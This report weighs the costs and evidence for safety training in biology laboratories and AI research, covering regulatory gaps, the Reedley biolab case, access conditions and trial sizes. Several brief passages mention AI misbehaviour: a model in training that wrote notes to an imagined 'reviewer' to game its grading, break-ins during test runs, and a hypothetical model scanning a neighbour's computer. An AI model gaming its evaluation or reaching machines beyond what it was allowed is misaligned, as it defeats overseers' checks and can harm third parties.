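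Training local people as trainers may save money, but only in the long run. Shumba, Nzombe and colleagues (*Weighing the costs*, 2014) studied a programme in Zimbabwe to improve the quality of laboratory work, of which safety is only one part. The programme spent about $5,900 per laboratory with local trainers, including the cost of training them, and $5,800 with outside ones. For a national expansion, they estimated that outside trainers would cost $58,000 for each group of 12 laboratories. Local trainers would cost $15,000 per group, after an initial $86,000 to train 20 of them. Both approaches would cost $116,000 for two groups, and local trainers would be cheaper from the third onwards. The estimates leave out the salaries of trainees and local trainers.

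The saving depends on the trainers staying. If half of them left early and replacing them cost the same per person, the programme would break even after three groups instead of two. Shumba and colleagues suggest an agreement not to reassign trainers for two years.

A free course doesn't help people who can't leave work to take it. *Assessment of post-pandemic NAAT-based diagnostic capacity among laboratories* reports that 17 of 26 Indonesian laboratories had received biosafety training. Several laboratories found training difficult to provide because they had too little money or nobody to cover for absent staff.

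### How financial pressure affects injuries

Research on other industries links tight finances to more injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched US injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 companies. When a company had 22 cents more debt per dollar of assets (one standard deviation), its injury rate the next year was 5.6% higher, and its rate of injuries that kept people off work was 6.5% higher. At an average workplace, a 5.6% increase is about one extra injury a year for every 430 workers.

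Debt may not cause the injuries, since a badly run company could both borrow more and injure more people. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore examined three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a tax break on foreign profits in 2004, the credit squeeze of 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the oil price. Injuries generally fell when companies had more cash and rose when they had less. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that increasing cash flow by one standard deviation would reduce injuries by roughly 8% to 12%.

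The oil test covered only 150 workplaces owned by 19 companies, and unseen differences between companies could have affected any of the three tests, though they are unlikely to have skewed all three in the same direction. An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that that study was small and counted violations, which a company can avoid while still cutting spending that prevents injuries.

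They also point out that a company short of cash may reject safety spending that would pay for itself, because the savings come later than the cost. A course can therefore pass the break-even test and still be cut in a bad year.

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) found signs of both less spending and more haste. They compared US companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. According to OHS Insider, about one in 24 workers was injured in the first group and one in 27 in the second. After adjustment for other factors, injury rates were 5% to 15% higher when a company met or just beat its forecasts.

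The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which can include training. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel's own summary, adds that the link was weaker in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, in heavily unionised industries, and in firms with many government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. This fits the break-even rule, because employers who bear more of the loss have more to gain from preventing it.

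Neither study isolated spending on training, so it is unclear how many of the injuries came from cutting courses. The figures also don't carry over directly to AI research, where working faster doesn't cause back injuries. The finding that workload mattered as well as spending is more useful to an AI team.

### When AI work outruns the checks

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Its automated monitors reviewed every environment, but a person had to rule on each one they flagged. In April, Anthropic began a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments it was using. One group rebuilt the underlying software while the people who had made the environments tested and repaired them. Over 10% of the environments were faulty, and Anthropic put these back into use only after repairs and a new certification.

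Anthropic's security team began a separate company-wide effort the same month. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers switched from training models to safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

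Anthropic suspects that its work on the environments prevented worse incidents. Its experiment with 80 faulty environments gives this some support, because the model trained on them behaved worse than the company's publicly available models in the same simulations. But the experiment doesn't show how much the freeze itself achieved. The company also admits that its security effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. The freeze protected one team's time, but another team's connection still went unchecked. The earliest of the three break-ins the company disclosed in July dated from April, the month the freeze began.

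The amount of work to check is still growing. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI gets over three days' worth of research from its AI agents for each day its human researchers work. If checking a day's output takes 45 minutes, checking three more days' worth takes over two hours. A researcher who has only the original 45 minutes will check less of it, however well trained.

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers days to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes a current tester who called this reckless. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that people involved said tests were less thorough and resources insufficient. OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations faster and that it still tested thoroughly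 for catastrophic risks.

Automation can save a great deal of time, so a shorter test isn't necessarily worse. But Windows Central reports that testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into the work, and some checks can't be sped up. Only a 24-hour rehearsal would have revealed the automatic shutdown behind one of Anthropic's incidents, and that would take up one day of a five-day test.

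OpenAI had faced a similar complaint about GPT-4o in 2024. According to Windows Central, the company sent invitations to the launch party before its safety team had run the tests, and a source said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. None of the complaints was about the testers' skill, so more training would not have addressed them.

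Companies sometimes delay a model over safety concerns despite commercial pressure. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Two months later, The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), retelling an Axios report, said staff at both companies had accused management of putting the AI race ahead of safety.

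### Cheaper ways to train

The table compares some options for a hypothetical team of 20, five of whom work with models whose safeguards are off. It assumes 100 hazardous runs a year and eight-hour days.

| Option | Staff time a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Four-day course for everyone | 80 days | Most of the time goes to people who rarely meet the hazard |
| Four days for the five, half a day for the other 15 | 27.5 days | Someone may start hazardous work without the longer course |
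| Ten-minute drill for two people before each hazardous run | About 4 days | People may start rushing through it |
| One-day course for the five, shared with other laboratories | 5 days, plus a share of the preparation | It can't cover the team's own machines and contacts |
| Authority to stop a run, with four false alarms that each cost two people a day | 8 days | People won't use it if they expect blame |

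Matching the amount of training to each person's risk usually saves the most. With *e* and *L* as before, training is worth up to $4,500 a year for someone with a 3% chance of causing an incident, but only $150 for someone with a 0.1% chance. Giving both the same $1,500 course would spend too little on the first person and far too much on the second. Linking account permissions to training records, as with sign-offs, addresses the main weakness of this approach.

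A drill before a run should cover what is different about that run. The two people might name the machines the model may touch, find the stop command, and say who they would call if an alert came at midnight. They can do this in ten minutes only if software has already tested the connections.

Sharing a course spreads the cost of writing it. CITI Program charges non-profit organisations $675 a year per site to add a course to their subscription, which is cheaper than individual fees once seven people take it. The Public Health Agency of Canada offers a 45-minute online module on good laboratory practice that any laboratory could start from. Small AI groups could share practice environments in the same way, then spend an hour covering their own network and emergency contacts.

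People who attend a shared course can also teach others. Shrivastava, Poxon and colleagues (*Leveraging gains from African Center for Integrated Laboratory Training*, 2021) surveyed people who had taken free laboratory courses in Johannesburg, including the biosafety course. Of the 203 who replied, 65 said they had since trained others, an average of 71 each. That comes to about 4,600 people, but the figure is self-reported, and the survey didn't measure what those people learned.

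All of these options need protected time. If 20 people each spend four days a year on training, the team loses 80 working days, or over a third of one person's year. A manager who still plans for full output is in effect asking people to train in the evenings or skip it. It is better to put the days in the project plan and pay for cover. A central budget also helps. For example, University of California staff pay only a refundable $150 for the Irvine course, so a laboratory head there doesn't have to choose between training and supplies.

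Authority to stop work has little effect on a schedule until someone uses it. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned, a sign that it had learned to game its grading. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. A smaller team can prepare for such losses by including a few spare days in every schedule, so that a tester can stop a run for a false alarm without making everyone late.

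### When to buy a barrier instead

Some of the training budget may do more good if spent on a technical barrier, especially if the same mistake can happen on every run. Suppose each person on a 20-person team has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $500,000 incident. The team's expected loss is $100,000 a year, and training that prevents 30% of incidents would save $30,000 of that. A network that blocks outside connections by default might prevent 75% and save $75,000.

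The barrier also lowers the amount worth spending on training. With the network in place, the expected loss is $25,000, and the same training would save $7,500, or $375 per person. A $1,500 course would no longer be worth the money, but a short drill could be. The drill should focus on mistakes the network can't prevent, such as publishing a dangerous dataset or sending a transcript to the wrong person.

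Safe default settings are particularly useful under deadline pressure. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so an employee in a hurry doesn't create a hazard by forgetting to block it. But someone in a hurry may also switch off a barrier that gets in the way. Requiring a second person's approval makes that less likely, provided that person isn't working to the same deadline.

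Training is a better use of money than a barrier when the decision differs each time, or when the barrier would cost more than the loss it prevents. On the same assumptions, a six-month, two-person project has an expected loss of $5,000, too little to justify a $20,000 monitoring system. The pair can still disconnect the test machine from the network for almost nothing. If their test needs a live connection that they can't afford to monitor, they should use a harmless substitute or drop the test.

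## Reaching people whose work is not registered

Unregistered work is research that no regulator, funder or institution has on record. A two-person project too small for a monitoring system may also be too small for outsiders to know about. Such work may be legal and quite safe, but nobody can inform the researchers that they need training.

### How laboratory work escapes a register

In Canada, the need for a licence depends on the pathogen, regardless of who funds the work. Someone who grows a risk group 2 bacterium in a garage needs a licence and has the same duties under it as a university. Risk group 1 organisms are exempt, which deliberately leaves most amateur biology outside the system.

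In the United States, many duties apply to pathogen researchers only if they receive federal money or work with listed agents. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, published in November 2023, found that the federal government did not oversee privately funded pathogen research unless it involved select agents. People could buy most pathogens without the photo ID required for cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine.

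Other laws still applied. US workplace rules on blood-borne pathogens, for instance, cover private employers too. But they protect only employees, so they don't cover someone working alone, and inspectors can't visit a laboratory they don't know about.

Federal policies introduced in 2026 are still mostly tied to federal funding. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) describes a policy on dangerous pathogens that applies to federally funded research. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, the policy covers all pathogens and bars funding for seven kinds of experiment. Violators can lose their federal money and become ineligible for new life science grants for five years, but these penalties do not threaten someone who has no grant. The government also wants to control privately funded research, but would need Congress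 to pass a new law. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* finds the same gap in the rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

Canada's rules have fewer gaps, but a licensing system doesn't reveal people who never apply. Its main advantage is that inspectors who find an unlicensed laboratory can act on the missing licence alone.

### The laboratory in Reedley

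In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a supposedly vacant warehouse. Inside, she found laboratory equipment, thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice. The CDC later counted at least 20 infectious agents, including HIV and tuberculosis, according to ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). A House committee found that the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, and his associates had been able to buy pathogens from accredited US laboratories.

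In May 2026, a jury found Zhu guilty on 12 counts. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California's *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator* reports that he had fraudulently sold more than a million COVID-19 tests and lied to the Food and Drug Administration about who he was. None of the convictions concerned the pathogens, as Reedley's city manager told ABC30. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reports that the court had scheduled a motion for a new trial for 16 November 2026 and sentencing for 14 December. State officials were due to clear out the warehouse on 9 November, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026).

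Officials disagree about how dangerous the laboratory was. The U.S. Attorney's Office says the FDA, CDC and FBI determined that the pathogens came from a failed attempt to manufacture tests and posed no risk to humans. The House committee had earlier called the risk unknowable, because many vials had no label or a coded one and the CDC had refused to test any. The agencies could draw on a criminal investigation, but the committee's objection still holds for any vial that nobody tested.

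Zhu's fraud was deliberate, so training would not have stopped it. His employees are more relevant. They had previously been phone salespeople, supermarket workers, childcare workers and stay-at-home parents, and prosecutors say he chose inexperienced people who would not ask questions. An inspection of his earlier site in Fresno found pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers. In Reedley, a man who looked after the mice said he was told to throw dead ones into a dumpster. People in such jobs can expose themselves or others to hazards without meaning to, and an employer with something to hide is unlikely to train them.

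The Fresno County Economic Development Corporation could have reached a few of Zhu's staff, because it had placed them in their jobs. It is a public organisation that finds work for unskilled people and subsidises employers who hire them. An agency like this could ask employers whether a job involves animals, blood or cultures, and give each worker the number of someone to call.

In *Letter Calling for an Hearing on H.R.5747*, Costa, Kiley, Valadao and colleagues (2026) were still asking in February for a hearing on a bill that takes a different approach. H.R. 5747 would make distributors of highly pathogenic agents verify buyers' identity and intended use and record each transfer. It would also order a study of whether to create a database of high-containment laboratories. The transfer records might have drawn attention to purchases like Zhu's, though he used a false name. The database probably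 would not have helped, because the warehouse, which kept pathogens in soda bottles, was not a high-containment laboratory.

Equipment is also hard to track. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment* describes an official audit, which found that federal agencies sold surplus laboratory equipment subject to export controls to apparent resellers between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

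### Amateurs working in good faith

Most people who do science at home have nothing to hide, and officials who treat them like Zhu will make them harder to reach.

In late February 2026, the FBI and hazardous materials crews searched a rented home in Irvine, California, where a 17-year-old about to finish a degree at UC Irvine had set up a chemistry laboratory. *Law Enforcement Investigate Teen's Experiments in Irvine Again* (2026), a local news report, says the landlord raised the alarm, while ABC7's *Hazmat response in Irvine is tied to same teen* (2026) says a maintenance worker did. The family could not go home for days. On 7 July, a report of a chemical odour brought police, firefighters and the FBI to the family's new home nearby, where he had resumed his experiments, but nobody ordered an evacuation.

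The family's lawyer called the second visit another misunderstanding. He said that anyone can buy the chemicals, that prosecutors had brought no charges after the first search and that he expected none after the second. Neither report mentions an injury, so the case is not evidence that the teenager was careless.

The case shows how a home laboratory can come to official attention. Someone sees unfamiliar equipment or smells something and calls the police, perhaps because they don't know who else to call. An amateur who has been through that may hesitate to ask an official for advice. A university safety office might be less intimidating, but it is responsible for the university's laboratories, not for work students do at home.

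Many amateur biologists are easier to find because they share a workspace. In 2013, the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, surveyed 305 of them, and only 8% worked exclusively at home. The survey is old and probably missed people who avoid groups. Still, it suggests that community laboratories such as Genspace, which opened in New York in 2010, can reach a good share of amateurs by giving a safety class before anyone starts lab work.

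People at home can make the same mistakes as professionals. An American company's home gene-editing kits were supposed to contain a harmless laboratory strain, but in 2017 German authorities tested them and found disease-causing bacteria. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control judged the risk to users to be low, but the buyers were mistaken about what they were handling, as were the Canadian staff who examined *Brucella canis* on an open bench. A Canadian buyer might have needed a licence without knowing it.

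### Unregistered work in AI research

Because AI research has no equivalent of a pathogen licence, far more of it is unregistered. People who modify openly released models are probably the largest unregistered group. They can download a model and train it further on their own data without telling anyone. In the analysis of 57 leading biological AI tools that Chan and colleagues cite, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Very few biological models have safeguards to make up for a user's lack of training, as the figures from Hanke and colleagues showed.

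A list of models would also miss the systems people build by combining them. Chan and colleagues explain that a general model can do more when connected to other software that lets it plan and act, and can even give help that it would refuse to give on its own. One such system, CRISPR-GPT, guided junior researchers through successful gene-editing experiments. A hobbyist who connects an ordinary chatbot to a design tool and a laboratory robot may therefore create a capability that no developer has tested.

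Chan and colleagues also suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Such people know enough to attempt something ambitious, and those who work outside an institution may have no supervisor.

Small developers of biological tools are often easier to identify than independent testers, since they usually publish under their own names. A university group may have a biosafety committee that has never considered software, and a start-up may have no committee. An independent tester who tries out an open model's hacking ability on a home network needs no permission from its developer, and may never have heard of the incidents in summer 2026.

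Large companies have unregistered work too, such as the evaluations that Anthropic's security effort missed in spring 2026. An engineer who starts a quick test may leave no record except a line in a computing bill. The company can't train or supervise people for a hazardous test it doesn't know about.

### Whom the AI rules reach

Recent AI laws reach few of these people. They concentrate on the largest developers and mostly require them to publish, report and accept audits.

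| Rule | Whom it reaches | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4, as adopted in 2024 | Organisations that supply AI systems or use them professionally | Ensure staff know enough about AI |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties reserved for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers |
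| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of advanced models, with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large developers of advanced models | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Companies that signed voluntarily | Form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors |

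Only the EU duty is mainly about what staff know. It has applied since February 2025 and extends to contractors who operate AI systems for an organisation. It does not require employers to teach any particular skill, so a general course on chatbots might satisfy it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy, so employers should check the wording in force before relying on it.

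The EU Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, most testing before a product reaches the market, and people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Many accidents with dual-use capabilities would begin in that kind of work. People who modify a large general-purpose model are also generally free of most of the duties on such models. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a modifier normally counts as the model's provider only after using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

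The American laws' size limits exclude small developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, but those audits won't identify hobbyists. The accord reaches even fewer organisations. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month.

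Computing thresholds also suit general models better than biological ones. The largest version of Evo 2, the DNA model whose developers tried to exclude dangerous viruses, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion base pairs. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each base pair, its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 2% of California's threshold. A 2023 US executive order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, 10²³ operations, which Evo 2 exceeded. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

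A student who had to write a safety framework before adjusting a model would probably give up or ignore the rule, and most such projects are harmless. These are good reasons to exempt small developers, but exempt developers also miss any training that might have come with the paperwork.

### Training as a condition of access

People who are not on any register still need things from others, such as models, computing power, data or DNA. A supplier can ask them to complete training before providing these, without knowing anything else about their work.

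The clearest precedent is PhysioNet, an online platform for health research that holds detailed records of hospital patients. Before downloading restricted records, users must take a course on research with human data, sign an agreement and give a reference. Independent researchers can qualify, so making the course a condition of access brings training to people who have no employer to provide it. In 2023, the platform warned users not to send restricted records to online services such as ChatGPT, a hazard that older courses are unlikely to have covered. PhysioNet's example doesn't show whether the training prevents misuse, because there is no comparable group of users who skipped the course.

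Data on dangerous pathogens could work the same way. The levels that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would leave most biological data unrestricted, so a course could apply only to people who use the small restricted part.

Developers have the most control over models with reduced safeguards, because testers can't get the same model elsewhere. Anthropic already makes outside organisations follow its rules for such tests. It could also ask each tester to find a hidden connection in a practice environment, as Ruth did, before issuing an access key. This requirement would be much less effective for an openly released model, because anyone who completed an exercise on the download page could post a copy of the model elsewhere.

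Computing power is a poor checkpoint for outsiders because adapting a small model may take only a few hours on rented or home equipment. A rule for large training runs would mostly reach teams that are already known. Inside a company, though, computing power may be the best checkpoint. The scheduling software could block a job until someone had entered its owner, its purpose and the state of its safeguards, and then check whether the owner had a sign-off. Even a quick, informal test would take a minute longer to start, but the company would know about it.

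DNA suppliers meet people at a later stage. Chan and colleagues call synthesis the natural place for a safeguard because it turns a digital sequence into a physical molecule. A supplier could give first-time customers a short lesson on what to check before ordering a design that an AI model proposed. The lesson would help with honest mistakes that screening can miss, since screening has often relied on similarity to known hazards and AI can produce sequences quite unlike them. But benchtop machines increasingly let people make DNA without ordering it. Manufacturers could include the lesson with each machine they sell, though second-hand buyers would miss it.

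Competitions reach beginners who may have no other contact with the field. The student competition iGEM teaches teams about dual use and requires them to file safety forms and seek approval before using organisms or parts that are not on its approved list. It can disqualify teams that break its rules. AI hackathons could borrow this structure. BlueDot recognises that its participants may want to build AI agents with access to biological tools, or write attack scenarios detailed enough to serve as instructions. An organiser could require teams to talk briefly with a facilitator before starting such a project, rather than rely on participants to ask when they are unsure. BlueDot offers no evidence that its advice changes what participants do, so organisers who try this should record how many plans change after the talk.

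A condition at publication comes late, when researchers find risks most burdensome to address. Journals and conferences also miss people who only post code. A website that hosts models could reach more of them by asking each uploader what the model was trained on, what else it might do and who has checked. Answering would take a few minutes. The questions would not help with someone who answers carelessly, but they might prompt someone who, like Urbina and his co-authors, had never thought about misuse.

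### When conditions drive people away

Placing conditions on access to a tool may push people towards tools without them. This is plausible for biological tools, since the riskier ones are generally no harder to get than the rest. Someone who dislikes one developer's course may find a similarly capable tool with no screening, no monitoring and no one to contact.

How much this matters depends on how many people leave and how much riskier they become. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a model, and a 20-minute exercise cuts accidents by 20% among those who complete it. If 100 people go elsewhere, the exercise still reduces the total number of accidents unless leaving makes those 100 more than 2.8 times as likely to cause one. If a two-day course has the same effect but drives away 400 people, the threshold falls to 1.3 times. On these illustrative figures, short exercises are better than long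 ones unless the long ones prevent far more accidents among those who complete them.

A hobbyist who means no harm usually takes whatever route is easiest, whereas a criminal will look for a way around any condition. A supplier can make the route that includes training the easiest by offering something useful in return, such as a ready-made closed environment for tests or a quick answer to technical questions.

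A download condition can also fail without driving anyone away, because users are likely to be as impatient as the hospital staff who closed their phishing lessons within seconds. A small task that people can't finish without doing the check would teach more than a page they can click through.

### Advice and reporting without punishment

Some people will never pass through a checkpoint, and the best hope is that they ask for help. In 2013, DIYbio.org, a network of amateur biologists, started an online service where anyone could ask volunteer biosafety professionals questions. This suits someone like the Irvine student or his neighbours better than an emergency call. But it depends on people knowing they have a question, and the owner of a contaminated kit would have had no reason to ask.

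An advice service also has to convince callers that it will not report them for minor faults. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, has long funded free, confidential visits that small businesses can request from consultants, who issue no fines. In return, the businesses must agree to correct any serious hazards the consultants find. An adviser to community laboratories or small AI developers could offer the same terms and explain at the start which dangers the adviser would have to report to the authorities.

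Aviation has the best-known example of reporting without punishment. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from pilots and others, and removed names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator, a separate agency, generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. People have sent in more than two million reports, which is good evidence that such a system can win trust. Its effect on accidents is much harder to measure, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period.

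AI has only part of such a system. SB 53 requires California to let both developers and members of the public report critical safety incidents. But the law defines these mainly as severe events, such as deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. The definition would exclude a case where an independent tester finds that a model scanned a neighbour's computer for ten minutes and did no damage. The tester may also fear a complaint to the police, and can avoid one by deleting the logs and telling nobody.

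A university or non-profit group could start a small reporting service for such cases. It could accept anonymous reports, help callers contain the problem and explain whether to notify the neighbour. Before callers give any details, it should tell them that it cannot promise immunity, which only prosecutors and regulators can grant. It could then turn common mistakes into practice exercises that anyone can download, so that people who never call can also learn from them.

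## Measuring whether the training prevents accidents

Comparing accident counts before and after a training programme is the obvious way to test it, but the counts include only reported accidents, so they can also rise or fall because reporting has changed. Canada's laboratory records show how hard it is to tell a change in accidents from a change in reporting, even where the law requires laboratories to report.

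### Why Canada's count rose

Canadian laboratories had 40 confirmed exposures in 2022, 63 in 2023 and 71 in 2024. The number of licences hardly changed, so the rate rose by 77% in two years. The 2022 count comes from *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023), the 2023 count from *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025), and the 2024 count from Tran and colleagues. The figures for 2016 to 2021 come from Balbontin and colleagues.

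| Year | Active licences | Confirmed exposures | Exposures per 1,000 licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 835 | 43 | 51.5 |
| 2017 | 905 | 42 | 46.4 |
| 2018 | 985 | 93 | 94.4 |
| 2019 | 996 | 61 | 61.2 |
| 2020 | 999 | 39 | 39.0 |
| 2021 | 1,027 | 44 | 42.8 |
| 2022 | 1,048 | 40 | 38.2 |
| 2023 | 1,057 | 63 | 59.6 |
| 2024 | 1,052 | 71 | 67.5 |

Much of the rise looks like a return to normal. The three lowest rates come from pandemic years, when many laboratories had fewer people on site. The 2024 rate is only 10% above the 2019 rate and well below the 2018 peak, which Balbontin and colleagues could not explain. Tran and colleagues compared 2024 with the 2016 to 2023 average of 55.5 and found a p-value of 0.099. If nothing had changed, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one year in ten.

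Better reporting probably contributed too. The Public Health Agency of Canada had promoted its reporting system through webinars, online courses and inspections, and Tran and colleagues think laboratories may have reported more as a result. In 2023, an inspection uncovered unreported exposures from as far back as 2016. The 2023 count seems to include some of these, which would make that year look worse than it was.

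After investigation, the agency ruled out 26 of 66 exposure reports in 2022 (39%) and 31 of 102 in 2024 (30%). This decline fits less well with the idea that laboratories simply began reporting trivial events, which should have raised the share ruled out, although laboratories may also have learned which events fall under the law. Infections are harder to overlook than splashes, but the two suspected or confirmed cases in 2022, four in 2023 and three in 2024 are too few to show a trend.

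Abalos and colleagues suggested that the rate fell in 2022 because laboratories had become more vigilant and knew more about safety. Tran and colleagues suggested that it rose because people had become more familiar with reporting. Both explanations may be right, but if every fall is attributed to safer work and every rise to better reporting, no result could show that training is failing. Trainers should therefore decide in advance what result would count as failure.

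The trend also depends on whether one counts incidents or people exposed. Between 2022 and 2023, the number of incidents rose by more than half, while the number of people exposed fell from 93 to 85. A single incident with *Brucella melitensis* accounted for 47 of the people exposed in 2022. The count of incidents also depends on which ones laboratories must report. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Voluntary Incident Reporting* describes 213 incidents that laboratories chose to report although the law didn't require it, such as exposures to unprocessed blood samples. If the law changed to cover these, the official count would jump even if laboratories were just as safe as before.

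In 2023, private companies in Canada held 533 licences and reported four exposures, while academic institutions held 216 and reported 32. Academic institutions therefore reported about 20 times as many exposures per licence, but the gap could come from larger laboratories, riskier work or more honest reporting. Licences are a crude basis for a rate, because one may cover a small company and another a large university department, but Canada has no workforce figures to use instead.

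### How good training can raise the count

A good course teaches people what counts as an exposure and whom to tell. Suppose it cuts exposures from 100 a year to 70, while the share that staff report rises from 29% to 64%, as it did at the Chinese hospital. Reports would rise from 29 to 45, and a manager who saw only the reports would think exposures had risen by 55%.

Comparing trained staff with an untrained group helps rule out changes that affect everyone. *Disease burden, influencing factors and trend-based surveillance of needlestick injuries* followed staff at one hospital over seven years. Its comparison group had 3.67 injuries per 100 person-years in the first period, 2.51 in the second and 3.58 in the third. If that group had taken a course at the start of the second period, the hospital could have credited the course with a temporary 32% fall. A comparison group doesn't solve the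 reporting problem, though, because the course changes reporting mainly among the people who take it.

### How large a trial would have to be

Even with perfect reporting, a trial that counted accidents would have to be very large. *Sample size calculation for multicentre efficacy trials of blood-stage malaria antigens* gives a standard formula for comparing two rates. With the usual statistical settings, it becomes:

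n = 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

Here *n* is the number of licence-years needed in each group, where a licence-year is one licensed laboratory observed for one year. *r₁* is the rate without the extra training, and *r₂* is the rate with it. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of finding an effect to 5% if the training does nothing, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power).

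Canada's 2024 rate gives *r₁* = 0.0675, and a 30% fall would make *r₂* = 0.04725. Their sum is 0.11475 and their squared difference is about 0.00041, so *n* is about 2,200 licence-years in each group. Canada has about 1,050 licences. If every laboratory took part and half went without the new course, the trial would take just over four years.

The required sample size depends heavily on the size of the effect, because the formula squares the difference between the rates. Detecting a halving of exposures would take only about 700 licence-years per group, while detecting a 15% cut would take about 9,550. The formula also assumes that exposures occur independently. If they cluster in a few laboratories, so that the variance of the counts is 1.5 times what the formula assumes, the 2,200 licence-years needed to detect a 30% fall become 3,300. *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions*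 covers the adjustment for such counts. If training also raised the share of exposures that people report from 60% to 86%, the data would show no fall even if actual exposures fell by 30%.

AI research has far fewer laboratories. If 50 AI teams had accidents at the Canadian rate, the same trial would take about 88 years. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs. At that rate, a trial that counted runs instead of teams would need about 3.5 million runs in each group.

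Whatever the unit, a trial designed to detect a 30% fall in accidents needs about 250 of them, roughly 148 in the untrained group and 104 in the trained one. A responsible AI laboratory would not wait for that many accidents to find out whether its course works, so teams need to measure something that happens more often and does less harm.

### What AI teams can measure instead

Each measure below gives results sooner than an accident count, but staff or managers can distort all of them.

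| Measure | What it captures | How people can game it | What makes that harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of seeded faults found | Whether people notice errors | Warn colleagues, or flag everything | New faults each time, and some environments with none |
| Observed checks | Whether people do the checks at work | Do them only when someone is watching | Unannounced visits, especially near deadlines |
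| Time from error to report | How quickly problems come to light | Leave out late cases, or start the clock at discovery | Take the starting time from logs |
| Near misses per 1,000 runs | How often a mistake gets as far as the last barrier | Keep quiet, or split one long run into many short ones | Count them from logs, and fix the definition of a run |
| Technical logs of checks | Whether a check ran, when and on which machine | Let a script run checks that nobody reads | Plant a failed result and see whether anyone responds |

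Planting faults in a scheduled exercise measures learning, the second of Kirkpatrick's four levels of training evaluation. A fault planted without warning in a harmless routine test comes closer to measuring behaviour, the third level. In both cases, false alarms must count against the score, as they do when trainees sort project plans.

Reporting times can mislead because they cover only the errors that eventually come to light. In Canada, the median delay was six days in 2023 and five in 2024. But the slowest quarter of reports in 2023 took more than 16 days, over twice the 2022 figure, because the inspection uncovered old exposures. Finding these hidden incidents was an improvement, but it made reporting times look worse. AI teams should measure the time before anyone notices an error separately from the time between noticing and reporting it, because monitoring mostly affects the first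 and training can do more about the second.

Accidents are easier to measure in AI research than in biology because a computer can log every command and every blocked connection. A biology laboratory has no record of every plate that someone opened outside a safety cabinet. Anthropic, for example, was able to search its test transcripts months after the runs had finished.

Logs also let a team distinguish changes in errors from changes in reporting. Suppose they record 20 blocked attempts to reach the internet in the six months before a course, of which staff reported five, and 14 in the six months after, of which staff reported ten. The team can see that near misses fell by 30% while reports doubled. The numbers are too small to prove that the course caused either change. But if near misses occurred once in every 1,000 runs, a trial would need about 150,000 runs in each group instead of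 3.5 million. It would need more if a few teams accounted for most of the near misses.

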